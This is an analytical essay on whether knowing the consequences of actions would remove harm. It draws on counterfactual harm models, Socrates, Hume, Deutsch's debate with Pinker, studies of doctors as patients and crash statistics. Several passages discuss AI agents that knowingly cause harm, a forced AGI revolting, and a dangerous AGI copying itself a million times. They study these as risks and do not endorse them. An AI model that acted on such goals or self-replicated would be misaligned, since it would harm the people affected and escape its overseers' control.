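# Would removing mistakes remove harm? Knowledge of consequences, human conduct and advanced AI

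## The claim and a simple model of it

Much of the harm people do comes from ignorance. A nurse gives penicillin to a patient whose allergy nobody wrote down, or a town builds houses on land that turns out to flood. Socrates went further and argued that all wrongdoing is a kind of ignorance, so that anyone who really understood what they were doing would do no wrong. Anyone who accepts this should expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to remove much of the harm in the world, possibly all of it, if AI systems come to foresee the results of actions far better than people do.

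The *strong claim* is that people would cause no harm if they knew all the consequences of their actions. The *weak claim* is that they would cause less harm if they knew more. A single person who harms someone while knowing exactly what the act will do refutes the strong claim. The weak claim can be true however many such people there are, as long as knowledge prevents more harm than it helps people cause.

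Driverless cars are an easy case for the weak claim. The World Economic Forum's *Can artificial intelligence be ethical?* (2016) predicts that these cars will save lives as they improve, because they will make fewer mistakes than human drivers. That is plausible partly because hardly any driver wants to crash, so without the mistake there is usually no motive to cause the harm.

Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, argues for the strong claim as applied to AI. He holds that a "full-spectrum" superintelligence, a mind far beyond ours that also grasps from the inside what every other being feels, could not wantonly hurt anyone. He considers the objection that sociopaths know their victims suffer and don't care. He replies that they know it only as a fact about behaviour, and that the ordinary human failure to take up another's point of view is "an epistemic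 limitation", a gap in knowledge.

If full knowledge of your pain includes feeling it as I feel mine, the strong claim is nearly true by definition, and it no longer concerns anything a forecast or a safety report could supply. So "knowledge" here means true beliefs about what an act will cause. Pearce's richer sense is then a further hypothesis about how such beliefs would affect a mind that held them vividly enough.

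### What counts as harm

According to the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition of harm, an act harms a person if that person would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not done it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson turned this definition into a quantity that a computer can calculate. They subtract how well off the person actually is from how well off the person would have been under some alternative action, count the difference only where it is positive, and average over the ways things might have gone.

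Suppose a disease kills half of the people who get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is the same. But half of the patients it kills would have lived without treatment, so treatment 2 harms one patient in ten, while treatment 1 harms nobody.

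Someone who had only the survival figures would know the result of each treatment but not which one does harm. Knowing the consequences therefore has to include knowing what would have happened otherwise, which requires a causal model as well as a record of outcomes. Richens and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions about what the person cares about, that an agent that optimises a score computed from outcomes alone will choose needlessly harmful actions after some change in its environment.

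Whoever applies the definition must choose an alternative to compare the act with, and that choice takes judgement. In an example from the appendices to *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. Compared with giving him the clubs, this leaves him worse off and so counts as harm, which seems absurd if she owed him nothing. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the same comparison is right. Two people who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether an act did harm, because they disagree about what the agent ought to have done instead.

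A related puzzle arises when someone else would have done the same harm. Alice robs Bob, but Eve would have robbed him a moment later, so Bob ends up no worse off than if Alice had not robbed him. Richens and colleagues therefore also measure *direct* harm, which holds Eve's conduct fixed and counts only what Alice's act does to Bob. Similarly, a polluter can argue that he didn't add to the total harm because a rival would have polluted the river anyway, but this argument doesn't apply to the direct harm.

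Instead of comparing an action with a default action, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), use a default *utility*, a level of well-being below which an outcome counts as bad, and test whether the action caused that outcome. Richens and colleagues respond with an example in which an officer leaves a drowning soldier in the water and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had gone in, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. The soldier dies either way, yet on their reading of the rival definition the officer has harmed him. The example favours comparing whole courses of events, though this requires specifying which alternative one means.

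In this report, an outcome is a harm if it leaves someone worse off than they would have been under a stated alternative action. An agent makes a mistake when it acts with a false or missing belief about the action's consequences. A false belief about what is right or valuable is a separate kind of error, a moral mistake, which someone can make while knowing all the facts.

### The choice rule

Knowing how much harm an act does doesn't determine how much to mind it. Richens and colleagues represent how much a decision-maker minds harm as a penalty, which can be zero (indifferent to harm), positive (averse to it) or negative (seeking it). In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, the same dose-response curve gives a best dose of 19.3 mg a day with no penalty and 17.3 mg with a penalty of 100.

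That penalty sets harm to a patient against benefit to the same patient. Most of what people call wrongdoing has a different shape, in which one party gains and another loses. A simple rule covers it. Let *b* be the agent's own gain from an act, *h* the harm it would do to others, *p* the probability the agent gives to that harm, and *w* the weight on others, meaning how much the agent counts one unit of someone else's loss against one unit of its own gain. The agent does the act when

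*b* > *w* × *p* × *h*.

An agent with *w* = 1 gives other people's losses the same weight as its own gains. An agent with *w* = 0 ignores other people's losses, and one with a negative *w* treats them as a reward.

Suppose a factory saves 100 by dumping its waste in a river instead of paying for proper disposal, and the dumping is certain to do 300 more harm to the people downstream. Different owners would respond differently to learning this.

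- An impartial owner (*w* = 1) believes that the chance of harm is only 10%. The expected harm comes to 30, against a gain of 100, so the owner dumps. On learning the truth the owner compares 300 with 100, and stops.
- A mostly selfish owner (*w* = 0.2) who knows the truth compares 0.2 × 300 = 60 with 100, and dumps. Believing in a 10% chance, the same owner would have compared 6 with 100. Information makes no difference.
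- Suppose the mostly selfish owner had wrongly feared a harm of 600. That gives 120 against 100, enough to hold the owner back. The truth brings the 120 down to 60, and the dumping starts.
- A spiteful owner (*w* = −0.5) stands to lose 20 by dumping, so *b* is −20. At a 10% chance of harm the right-hand side is −15, and since −20 is lower than −15 the owner leaves the river alone. Certainty turns −15 into −150, and the owner now pays 20 to poison the neighbours. (Any probability above about 13% would have been enough.)

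In all four cases, new information changes *p* or *h* but not *w*. It changes conduct only when it moves the right-hand side from below *b* to above it, or the reverse. For the original factory, where the harm is certain and *b* is 100, the threshold is *w* = 100/300, or one third. Fully informed owners refrain if their *w* is above one third and dump if it is below.

The strong claim must therefore be that nobody who knows enough will have a weight *w* low enough to make a harmful act worth doing. But if dumping caused a harm of only 80, even the impartial owner would do it for the gain of 100, and could compensate everyone downstream with 20 to spare. Few people would call that wrongdoing, so a defender should restrict the strong claim to harms that outweigh the gain, such as the factory's, which is three times the gain.

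The weak claim depends on how many owners of each kind there are. A valley might have ten such factories, six with impartial owners who underestimate the harm, three with mostly selfish owners who know the truth, and one with a mostly selfish owner who overestimates the harm. Nine factories dump, and the total harm is 2,700. If the truth is published, only four dump and the harm falls to 1,200, so in this valley the weak claim is true and the strong claim is false. Now suppose the same three owners know the truth, but six mostly selfish owners overestimate the harm and only one impartial owner underestimates it. Publishing the truth then raises the harm from 1,200 to 2,700.

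Psychologists and economists measure the weight people put on others. *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* (Qi, Vul and Powell, 2025) asked people to move a slider that set payoffs for themselves and for someone they knew, designed so that the chosen position equals *w*. In the first experiment, 30 participants did this for ten acquaintances each, including adversaries. The average weight was 0.86 for the person closest to them and −0.86 for the most distant, which means they would give up nearly a dollar to take a dollar away from that person. The money was hypothetical and the sample small, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The wide spread is more credible, and it means that the same person can be the impartial owner towards a friend and the spiteful owner towards an enemy.

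Experiments with real money give a similar range and expose a flaw in the rule. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A fixed weight does not fit the results. To explain why so many people turn down $3 when the proposer would keep $7, the middle group of players must have a weight of about −0.43. But proposers that spiteful would do better by demanding $7, and the middle group demanded $6. Levine got a good fit by letting each player's weight depend partly on how generous the opponent seems. He then used underlying dispositions of −0.9 for 20% of players, −0.22 for 52% and 0.29 for 28%.

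Those numbers come from small stakes between anonymous strangers, so they shouldn't be applied to factory owners. Fehr and Charness (2025) review a much larger body of evidence in *Social Preferences* and conclude that a large majority of people have social preferences of some sort and only a minority are purely self-interested. This is less reassuring than it sounds, since the owner with *w* = 0.2 is not purely self-interested either. Levine's idea that beliefs can affect *w* does carry over, because what I learn about you may change how much your loss matters to me. Holding *w* fixed is a simplification, and a defender of the strong claim has to challenge this assumption.

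### Knowing, judging and being moved

The rule helps separate three things that "if only they had known" can mean. The first is knowing what an act will bring about, which means having the right *p* and *h*. The second is knowing what is right, which in the factory case might mean knowing that the neighbours' losses *ought* to count in full. The third is being moved by that knowledge, so that people decide with the *w* they believe in. The mostly selfish owner may have read the toxicology report and sincerely agree that the neighbours matter as much as anyone, yet still decide with *w* = 0.2.

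Writers on AI have had to separate the same factors. Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), points out that for morality to restrain a superintelligent machine, there must be an objectively true morality, a sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and learning it must compel the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) likewise treats as a separate premise the claim that AIs that know about morality will let it determine their actions. Evidence for one factor is therefore not yet evidence for the next, though the factors may still go together in practice. Better prediction on its own is evidence only about *p* and *h*.

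### Adviser, tool and agent

Whose weight goes into the rule depends on the AI's role. As an *adviser*, it tells people what their actions will cause, and they decide. It corrects *p* and *h*, the person supplies *w*, and the four owners show what can follow. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) describes the hope that a superintelligence could be a once-and-for-all source of moral enlightenment and might even find a way to motivate us to act on it. Motivating people by raising their weights on others would change what they care about, which goes well beyond correcting their mistakes.

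As a *tool*, the AI carries out what a person has already decided. The weight is still the person's, but the system can also change the gain. If dumping saved the mostly selfish owner only 50, the 60 on the other side would be enough to prevent it. If the tool finds a way to save 100, the gain outweighs the 60 and the owner dumps, though no one is mistaken. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls it misuse when a user deliberately directs an AI system to cause harm against its developer's intent.

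As an *agent*, the AI has its own aims, and the *w* in the rule is the AI's. Shah and colleagues call it misalignment when a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and a mistake when the system did not know that its outputs would lead to that harm. They count a system as acting knowingly even if its training has led it to believe sincerely that a harmful action is good, so a moral mistake by an AI counts as misalignment. A misaligned system might also have no moral mistake to correct. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, argues that a superintelligence could know which goals are morally adequate and still, in most situations, have no reason from its own perspective to adopt them.

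Shah and colleagues add a fourth kind of risk, structural risk, which is harm that arises among many parties and that changing any one of them would not have prevented. The choice rule does not cover structural risk because it describes a single agent.

Making AI safer in one role can make it more dangerous in another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning future AI agents with broad competence, poses catastrophic risks if its goals depart from ours. They also argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants takes on the user's *w*, even if that user is the spiteful owner.

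## The argument that all wrongdoing is ignorance

Socrates would have denied that anyone could be like the mostly selfish factory owner, who knows better and dumps the waste anyway. His best-known argument for this is in Plato's *Protagoras* (in W.R.M. Lamb's translation of 1924), a dialogue from the fourth century BC. He is debating Protagoras, a sophist, or teacher who charged fees for lessons in how to live and get on in public life. Socrates argues that a man who gives in to pleasure and fails to do what is best has miscalculated. Most people, he complains, say that such a man often knows what is best, and they think of knowledge as a slave that pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about.

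### The argument in the *Protagoras*

The argument has four premises.

1. Pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. People call some pleasures of food, drink and sex bad, but only because disease and poverty follow. They call surgery and military service good, though painful, because health and the safety of the city follow. Socrates invites them to name any other standard and thinks they can't.
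2. Everyone pursues what they believe to be good. Nobody willingly goes after what he thinks is evil, or takes the greater of two evils when he could have the lesser.
3. The timing of a pleasure or pain makes no difference to how much it should count. Only the amount matters.
4. Pleasures and pains seem bigger when they are near, just as objects look bigger and sounds seem louder.

Socrates then considers the popular explanation that a man does what he knows to be bad because pleasure overcame him. If pleasure is the good, Socrates can replace "pleasure" with "good", and the explanation becomes that the man did something bad because good overcame him. Socrates imagines a rude questioner laughing at this. It makes sense to Socrates only if the man accepted a greater evil to get a smaller good. Nobody who saw their sizes correctly would do that, so the man must have misjudged them.

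Suppose a bottle of wine gives 10 units of pleasure tonight and 30 units of headache tomorrow. This evening the headache seems a fifth of its real size, or 6 units, so the drinker opens the bottle. If he could correct for the distance in time, he would compare 30 with 10 and leave the bottle shut. Socrates calls this skill the art of measurement and thinks it would save our lives. He concludes that being overcome by pleasure is just "ignorance in the highest degree".

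In terms of the choice rule, the drinker is both the agent and the victim. Socrates assumes that the drinker gives tomorrow's pain its full weight (*w* = 1) and is wrong only about its size, *h*. On that assumption, the conclusion follows.

Scholars disagree about whether Socrates himself believes the premise that pleasure is the good. Wilburn (2016) argues that Plato attributes it to the public and to Protagoras, and uses it to undermine Protagoras. If that is right, only people who equate pleasure with the good are committed to the argument's conclusion. But a defender could drop this premise and keep most of the argument, as long as the agent ranks everything on one scale. If the drinker can't compare the value of tonight's company with the value of tomorrow's work, giving in no longer means accepting less of the same thing.

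The premise about timing is more doubtful. A tower on the horizon looks small, but nobody believes it is small. Likewise, the drinker may know exactly how bad the headache will be but care less about it tonight because it comes tomorrow. He then has the right *h* but gives his future self a weight of one fifth, so he still compares 6 with 10 and drinks. He would behave the same way if he had underestimated the headache. One could distinguish the two cases by asking him at nine in the evening how bad he will feel, then asking him in the morning how bad he does feel. If his prediction was accurate, he made no error for an art of measurement to correct.

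### From one's own good to other people's

Socrates weighs only the chooser's own pleasures and pains. He lists "dominion over others", along with health and wealth, among the good things that painful efforts can bring. A conqueror who mastered the art of measurement might conquer more efficiently. A factory owner who measures only his own pleasures and pains will count his savings and leave out the harm downstream.

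Socrates needs a further premise to get from imprudence to wrongdoing. One possibility is that wronging others always harms the wrongdoer more than it benefits him. Plato has Socrates argue for something like this in another dialogue, the *Gorgias*, where he says that doing injustice is worse for a person than suffering it. The owner would then have failed to consider the damage to his own soul. Another possibility is that anyone who fully understands another person's pain will count it as his own, which is Pearce's view about superintelligence. Either premise would make the strong claim much more plausible, but each needs its own argument, and the point about near and distant pleasures supports neither.

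In the *Protagoras*, Socrates argues quickly that cowardice is ignorance. Everyone present agrees that honourable actions are good, and they have already agreed that the good is the pleasant. Going to war is honourable, so it must also be pleasant. A coward who refuses to go must therefore be ignorant of what is really dreadful. Protagoras nods "very reluctantly" at the last steps and then stops answering. His reluctance seems reasonable, because a soldier who dies for his city may do something admirable that is bad for him, and the premises rule this out without argument.

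### Aristotle, Augustine and Hume

Aristotle, in book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, objects that Socrates' conclusion plainly conflicts with how people behave. He distinguishes having knowledge from using it. A drunk can recite lines by the philosopher Empedocles without taking in what they mean, and appetite can put a sober person in a similar state. Such a person believes that he shouldn't eat sweets and also that sweet things are pleasant. When he notices that something is sweet, his desire leads him to act on the second belief, and he eats it.

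Aristotle therefore denies that people always pursue what they believe to be good. A belief may fail to guide what they do at that moment. Acting against one's own judgement of what is best is called *weakness of will*. Aristotle partly agrees with Socrates, because he thinks passion overpowers a person's grasp of the particular case, not knowledge in the full sense. One could call that a kind of ignorance. But more information about headaches won't cure it, because the drinker could recite all of it while pouring the wine. A reminder at the right moment or keeping no wine in the house might help.

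In the *Confessions* (written around 400 AD), Augustine describes how he and some friends stripped a neighbour's pear tree one night when he was sixteen. They weren't hungry, he had better pears at home, and they threw most of the fruit to pigs. He says he enjoyed the theft because it was forbidden, and loved the wrong itself. His account contradicts the claim that people pursue only what seems good to them. It does so more directly than Aristotle's example, because Augustine doesn't describe appetite overcoming his better judgement.

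A follower of Socrates can answer that the thrill was a pleasure, and so a good that Augustine was after. Augustine half agrees. He suggests that the theft gave him a feeling of power and freedom, and that he would never have done it alone. However, if acting on any motive counts as pursuing an apparent good, then acting from spite does too, since the spiteful owner who pays 20 to poison his neighbours is also getting something he wants. The premise then no longer excludes any motive.

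David Hume's reply, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), is that reason finds out what is true and which means lead to which ends, but can't by itself give anyone an end. In his view, a desire is open to rational criticism only if it rests on a false belief, for example that an object exists when it doesn't, or that a means will work when it won't. It isn't contrary to reason, he writes, to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to prefer a smaller good to a greater one, knowing that it is smaller.

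So Hume rejects the premise that a pleasure should count equally whenever it comes, if this means that anyone who weighs pleasures differently is mistaken. A man who cares less about tomorrow has made no error, whether or not his preference is unusual. Hume would also reject any premise that knowing about other people's pain guarantees caring about it. He does agree with Socrates about ordinary factual mistakes. Once we see that a belief was false, he says, the desire that rested on it gives way without a struggle. This is a good description of the impartial owner who stops dumping.

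Of the three replies, Hume's weakens the strong claim most. Aristotle's weak-willed man at least wants to do better, and Augustine was a boy showing off to his friends. But the mostly selfish owner can be calm and well informed, and have no regrets. Hume's view implies that he is not incoherent, though we would need evidence to know how common such people are.

### Deutsch's version

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, has revived the old claim in a much wider form. In *The Principle of Optimism*, a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he writes, "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." He means that no law of nature prevents progress, and that when we try to improve something and fail, it is always because we didn't know enough in time. He doesn't mean that things will turn out well.

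The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* questions whether ignorance explains Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Deutsch has an answer only because he defines "knowledge" so broadly in the book, as information that, once it exists in a suitable physical form, tends to keep itself in existence. In a passage that Nat Eliason copied into his notes, Deutsch adds that such information hardly ever arises except through the error-correcting processes of evolution or thought. By this definition, a bird's genes contain knowledge of how to build a wing, although no bird knows it. Laws, customs and ways of raising children can contain knowledge too. Deutsch could therefore say that Germans in 1932 didn't know how to keep a man like Hitler out of power.

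He also applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Joseph Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he starts from the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Such a machine could simulate any physical object, including a brain, so some program for an AGI must exist. There also couldn't be a kind of mind above AGI, because no physical system can compute anything that a universal machine can't.

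Deutsch next argues that nobody can list in advance the knowledge a problem will require. In 1900 no one would have looked for a new source of electricity in the properties of uranium, so a machine designed then without the ability to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. A creative machine also has to choose between paths, such as steam, electrochemistry and sunlight. Deutsch says it needs values to make that choice, and must be able to change them or it will eventually get stuck. He concludes that a creative machine can't also be obedient. It would be a person in his terms, since he defines people as "entities that can create explanatory knowledge" (quoted from the book on Goodreads).

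If AGIs are people, the ways we keep people from becoming dangerous should work on them too. Deutsch credits the Enlightenment with what the philosopher Karl Popper called traditions of criticism, which let a society stay stable while its members question everything in it. He guesses that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, and thinks we could do better with AGIs. He therefore expects them to be no more dangerous than people, provided we let them join society. He thinks forcing them to work for us would probably lead to a slave revolt.

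Pinker objected, citing Hume, that a system's goals are independent of its intelligence. He could see why a problem-solver would need unlimited knowledge, but not why it would need unlimited goals, and he pointed out that even a thermostat has a goal. Deutsch answered that a thermostat isn't creative. That doesn't seem to settle the question, because a machine could switch freely between steam, uranium and sunlight while always pursuing the same final goal of cheap electricity. The general form of Pinker's point is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

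Even if Deutsch is right that a creative mind must be able to revise its values, he still has to show that criticism would lead it to revise them in our favour. Children inherit attachments and fears that make them responsive to their upbringing, and an AGI might have none of these. The comparison with children also depends on each AGI being a separate individual. Software can be copied, so even if only one AGI in 100 million turned out to be dangerous, it could make a million copies of itself.

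### Rees's answer, and whether the broad claim is true by definition

Deutsch debated the astrophysicist Martin Rees in October 2015 at an event co-organised by the RSA, a London institution that promotes public debate. According to organism.earth's *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015), Deutsch argued that all problems come from a lack of knowledge. Rees answered that he was an optimist about technology but a pessimist about politics, and warned of catastrophic risks. In another talk, according to the RSA's summary, Rees said that science presents no obstacle, "even with present knowledge", to a sustainable world this century, and that the obstacles are political and social.

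In the ordinary sense of "know", Rees is describing a harm that people know how to prevent but don't. In Deutsch's sense, the political failure is itself a lack of knowledge, because nobody has yet worked out how to get governments to act. Rees and Deutsch could agree on every fact about climate policy and still disagree about whether ignorance causes the harm.

This makes it hard to say what would count against Deutsch's principle when people do harm knowingly. The principle does make a real claim about natural evils such as diseases and asteroids, because a plague that the laws of physics made impossible to cure would refute it. But the mostly selfish owner knows what dumping does and how to dispose of the waste properly. Deutsch can still say that the owner lacks moral knowledge. If the owner turns out to hold the right moral beliefs, Deutsch can say that he doesn't know how to live by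 them, and if he knows that too, that his neighbours didn't know how to stop him. If anything that would have prevented the harm counts as knowledge, then knowledge was missing whenever harm occurs, and the principle is true by definition.

One could say in the same way that all house fires are due to insufficient water, since enough water, applied soon enough, would have put out every one of them. But this doesn't explain why fires start, or help a town decide whether to spend its money on hydrants or safer wiring.

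A defender can reply that the broad principle is still good practical advice, because it encourages people to look for solutions instead of waiting for human nature to improve. For instance, if an engineer invented a cheaper way to treat the waste, the mostly selfish owner might gain so little from dumping that he would stop. New knowledge would then have prevented the harm, even though the owner had learned nothing about the consequences and cared no more about his neighbours than before.

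This is an advantage of Deutsch's broad conception of knowledge, but it doesn't show that Socrates was right. Socrates said that the wrongdoer himself would have acted differently if he had known, whereas Deutsch says that the evil could have been avoided if someone had known enough. An AI that only predicts the effects of actions supplies a small part of what Deutsch calls knowledge, and his principle gives no reason to think that this part would be enough.

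### Doctors as patients

The narrower claim that people make choices that are bad for themselves out of ignorance can be tested. If it is true, people who know far more than the rest of us about what is good for them should choose far better. Doctors who are ill provide one such test, much as ethics professors do for moral knowledge. How much these doctors care about other people hardly matters here, since skipping a pill mostly harms the person who skips it.

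Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2019), in *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, used the records of the American military health system from 2003 to 2013, which identify patients who are themselves military doctors. They compared these doctors with other officers who had the same insurance and attended the same base in the same year, and adjusted for age, sex, race, pay grade and earlier health. They also compared the doctors' family members with those of other officers. For most of the treatments they chose, guidelines say that nearly everyone in the group should get the treatment or that nearly everyone should avoid it. The results for the doctors themselves include these:

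| Care received | What guidelines recommend | Baseline rate | Difference for doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First caesarean, excluding twins and breech births | Fewer than now | 18.4% | −2.9 points |
| Any unnecessary test before low-risk surgery | None | 35.1% | −0.5 points (not significant) |
| All recommended yearly checks for diabetes | Everyone | 57.8% | +0.6 points (not significant) |
| Statins for at least 80% of the year, for heart disease | Everyone | 46.7% | −1.7 points (not significant) |
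| Days covered by blood-pressure medicine in the first year | All | 72.3% | +1.9 points |

The doctors did slightly better on some measures and no better on others. Their children were a little more likely to have some vaccinations. The doctors still went without blood-pressure medicine about 26% of the time. The study included only about 1,100 yearly records of doctors with diabetes, so that estimate is imprecise and the true difference could be as large as 5 points. Even then, more than a third of the doctors with diabetes would miss recommended care.

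Doctors might differ from other officers in ways that the records don't show, such as being busier or more wary of treatment in general. But a general dislike of treatment would lead them to have fewer unnecessary tests as well as fewer useful drugs, and a general liking for it would lead them to have more of both. Frakes and colleagues found small differences for both kinds of care, which makes it less likely that an unrecorded preference is hiding a large effect of knowledge.

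The study compares doctors with officers whose own doctors had presumably told them what to take, so it measures the effect of a medical education on top of ordinary medical advice. It doesn't show that doctors act against their own judgement, because some may have good reasons to skip a drug, such as side effects. Still, a Socratic would have expected a much larger effect. A doctor with heart disease who goes without statins for months is unlikely to lack information about what they do.

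An earlier study seems more encouraging. In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) compared mothers who were doctors with other mothers from educated families, using first births in California between 1996 and 2005 and births in Texas. They summarise the result as doctors being about 10% less likely to have a caesarean. The gap was 2.1 percentage points (7%) in California and 2.8 points (8.5%) in Texas. The California gap came entirely from caesareans that obstetricians decided on after labour had begun, where the guidelines are vague and a patient has no time to get a second opinion. The mothers who were doctors and their babies also had fewer complications, which suggests that these mothers weren't just taking more risks.

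Two further comparisons support the idea that knowledge was responsible. Among mothers in Texas, doctors in the specialties closest to childbirth or surgery had a caesarean rate about 4 percentage points below that of non-doctors, while for doctors in other specialties the gap was about 1 point. Johnson and Rehavi also compared ordinary Californian hospitals, where a caesarean usually brings in more money than a vaginal birth, with hospitals owned by an insurer that paid its doctors salaries and had reason to avoid expensive surgery. Mothers who weren't doctors had a caesarean rate almost 5 points lower in the insurer's hospitals, while mothers who were doctors had about the same rate in both. This comparison is less certain than the main result because only 520 of the doctors gave birth in the insurer's hospitals. Johnson and Rehavi admit that obstetricians may also take extra care with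 a colleague.

The two studies nearly agree on caesareans. Frakes and colleagues point out that their own significant estimates, reductions of 15% for doctors and 6% for doctors' family members, are close to the earlier study's 10%. They call the effect modest because they compare it with the World Health Organization's recommendation, which would have cut the caesarean rate by more than half. A 10% reduction is worthwhile, but it is a small part of the recommended cut.

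A plausible explanation for the remaining difference, between childbirth and the other kinds of care, is that ignorance is a bigger obstacle in childbirth than in taking medication. Socrates is roughly right about childbirth, since a woman in labour usually can't judge whether she needs an operation, and medical training lets her question the advice. Aristotle is roughly right about medication, since a man with heart disease already knows that he should take his pills. He has to do it every day for years, and a medical degree doesn't help much with that.

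Unnecessary tests before surgery don't fit this explanation neatly, because medical training should help patients refuse those too, and overall it didn't. Frakes and colleagues suggest that even well-informed patients mostly defer to whoever is treating them. Patients may also think a blood test isn't worth arguing about. Doctors who were patients did have fewer unnecessary chest X-rays, which carry a small cancer risk. The gap was about 2 percentage points on a rate of just under 10%. There is also disagreement about the role of money. If knowledge protects patients from obstetricians who profit from surgery, the effect should be larger where providers are paid per procedure. Frakes and colleagues compared care on military bases, where doctors earn a salary, with care off base, where fees per service are more common, and found no such pattern.

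If Johnson and Rehavi are nevertheless right about the mechanism, harm can disappear because patients learn enough to refuse unnecessary surgery, even though the obstetrician knows the same facts and has the same motives as before. Socrates' argument leaves this possibility out. In their model, the obstetrician knows exactly which patients need a caesarean and makes an extra profit *m* on each operation. The obstetrician also believes that there is a probability *q* that the patient is well informed and will therefore refuse unnecessary surgery and resent the advice. In the simplest version, the obstetrician lowers the level of medical need at which surgery is recommended by *m*(1 − *q*)/2*q*. This reduction is half of *m* if half of the patients are well informed, twice *m* if only a fifth are, and zero if all of them are.

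## How much harm comes from mistakes

The studies of doctors cover choices that mostly affect the person who makes them. Road crashes are better evidence of how much harm to others would disappear if people stopped making mistakes. Hardly anyone crashes on purpose, the police keep records, and driverless taxis in a few American cities have driven enough miles to be compared with human drivers.

### The 94% figure

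People who expect automation to end crashes often say that human error causes 94% of them. The figure comes from a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. Between 2005 and 2007 its investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, a sample that represents about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. For each crash they normally chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event, such as a car leaving its lane, that made the crash happen. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) assigns the critical reason to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%. The rest are unknown.

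Of the reasons assigned to drivers, 41% were failures to notice something, 33% were bad decisions such as driving too fast for the conditions, and 11% were errors of control such as overcorrecting. Another 7% were mostly cases of drivers falling asleep.

The same fact sheet warns that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". It is often only the last failure in a chain. Streetsblog (2020) complains that organisations ignore this warning, starting with the US Transportation Secretary. The investigators also examined vehicles only from the outside, so they may have missed some mechanical faults.

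*Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes a crash from the survey in which a woman was driving an old car downhill round a bend in the rain, at close to the 40 mph speed limit. The car hit standing water, spun across the road and struck a utility pole, seriously injuring her. Its rear tyres had no tread left, so the investigators gave the tyres as the critical reason and listed her speed and the wet road as associated factors. The survey therefore counts the crash among the 2% assigned to vehicles, although she was driving too fast for the conditions. Better tyres, a lower speed or a better-drained road might each have prevented it.

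When crashes happen only because several things went wrong, the percentages that each remedy would prevent can add up to more than 100%. Suppose that ending driver inattention would prevent 60 out of 100 crashes and ending speeding would prevent 50, with 30 crashes counted in both figures because either change would prevent them. Ending both would then prevent 80 crashes. Harm therefore doesn't divide neatly into a part due to mistakes and a part due to other things. It is more useful to ask how much harm would remain if a particular kind of mistake stopped and everything else stayed the same.

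### What better perception would prevent

In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020), Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby put this question to the crashes in NHTSA's survey. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American car insurers fund. They sorted the things drivers did wrong into five types:

- sensing and perceiving, such as not noticing a hazard
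- predicting, such as misjudging what another driver will do
- planning and deciding, such as speeding or following too closely
- execution, such as steering too hard to avoid something
- incapacitation, such as being drunk or asleep.

They then imagined that every vehicle drove itself, saw better than a person, and never got drunk or tired. They assumed this would prevent the crashes that involved only perception errors (23%) and those that involved incapacitation (10%). The other 67% could remain. Errors in planning and deciding contributed to 41% of all crashes, errors in execution to 23%, and errors in prediction to 17%. These add up to more than 67% because many crashes had more than one factor.

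The 33% could be too low because Mueller and her co-authors counted a crash among those that could remain if the driver was both speeding and looking at a phone, even though seeing the hazard sooner might have been enough to avoid it. It could also be too high because it assumes sensors that work perfectly, as IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) points out.

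An industry consortium, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, objected that automated cars would prevent other kinds of crashes too. According to the technology news site Fudzilla, the consortium used the study's numbers to argue that 72% of crashes were avoidable if you included those caused by speeding and breaking traffic laws.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Mueller and colleagues say that speeding and disobeying traffic laws reflect drivers' preferences, so designers will have to put safety above passengers' wishes when the two conflict. A car with perfect sensors can still do 50 in a 40 mph zone if its maker lets a passenger choose the speed. Most of the difference between 33% and 72% therefore depends on which instructions the car follows.

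### Knowing the odds and knowing the outcome

It isn't obvious whether speeding counts as a mistake. Speeding drivers have usually decided to speed, but they don't intend or expect to hit anyone. Whether knowledge would stop them depends on the kind of knowledge.

Suppose a driver gains 1 by speeding on a trip, and speeding carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian, a harm of 10 million. The expected harm is 10. An impartial driver (*w* = 1) who had underestimated the risk would slow down on learning the true risk. But a driver with *w* = 0.05 counts the expected harm as 0.5, which is less than his gain, so he speeds even though he knows the risk exactly.

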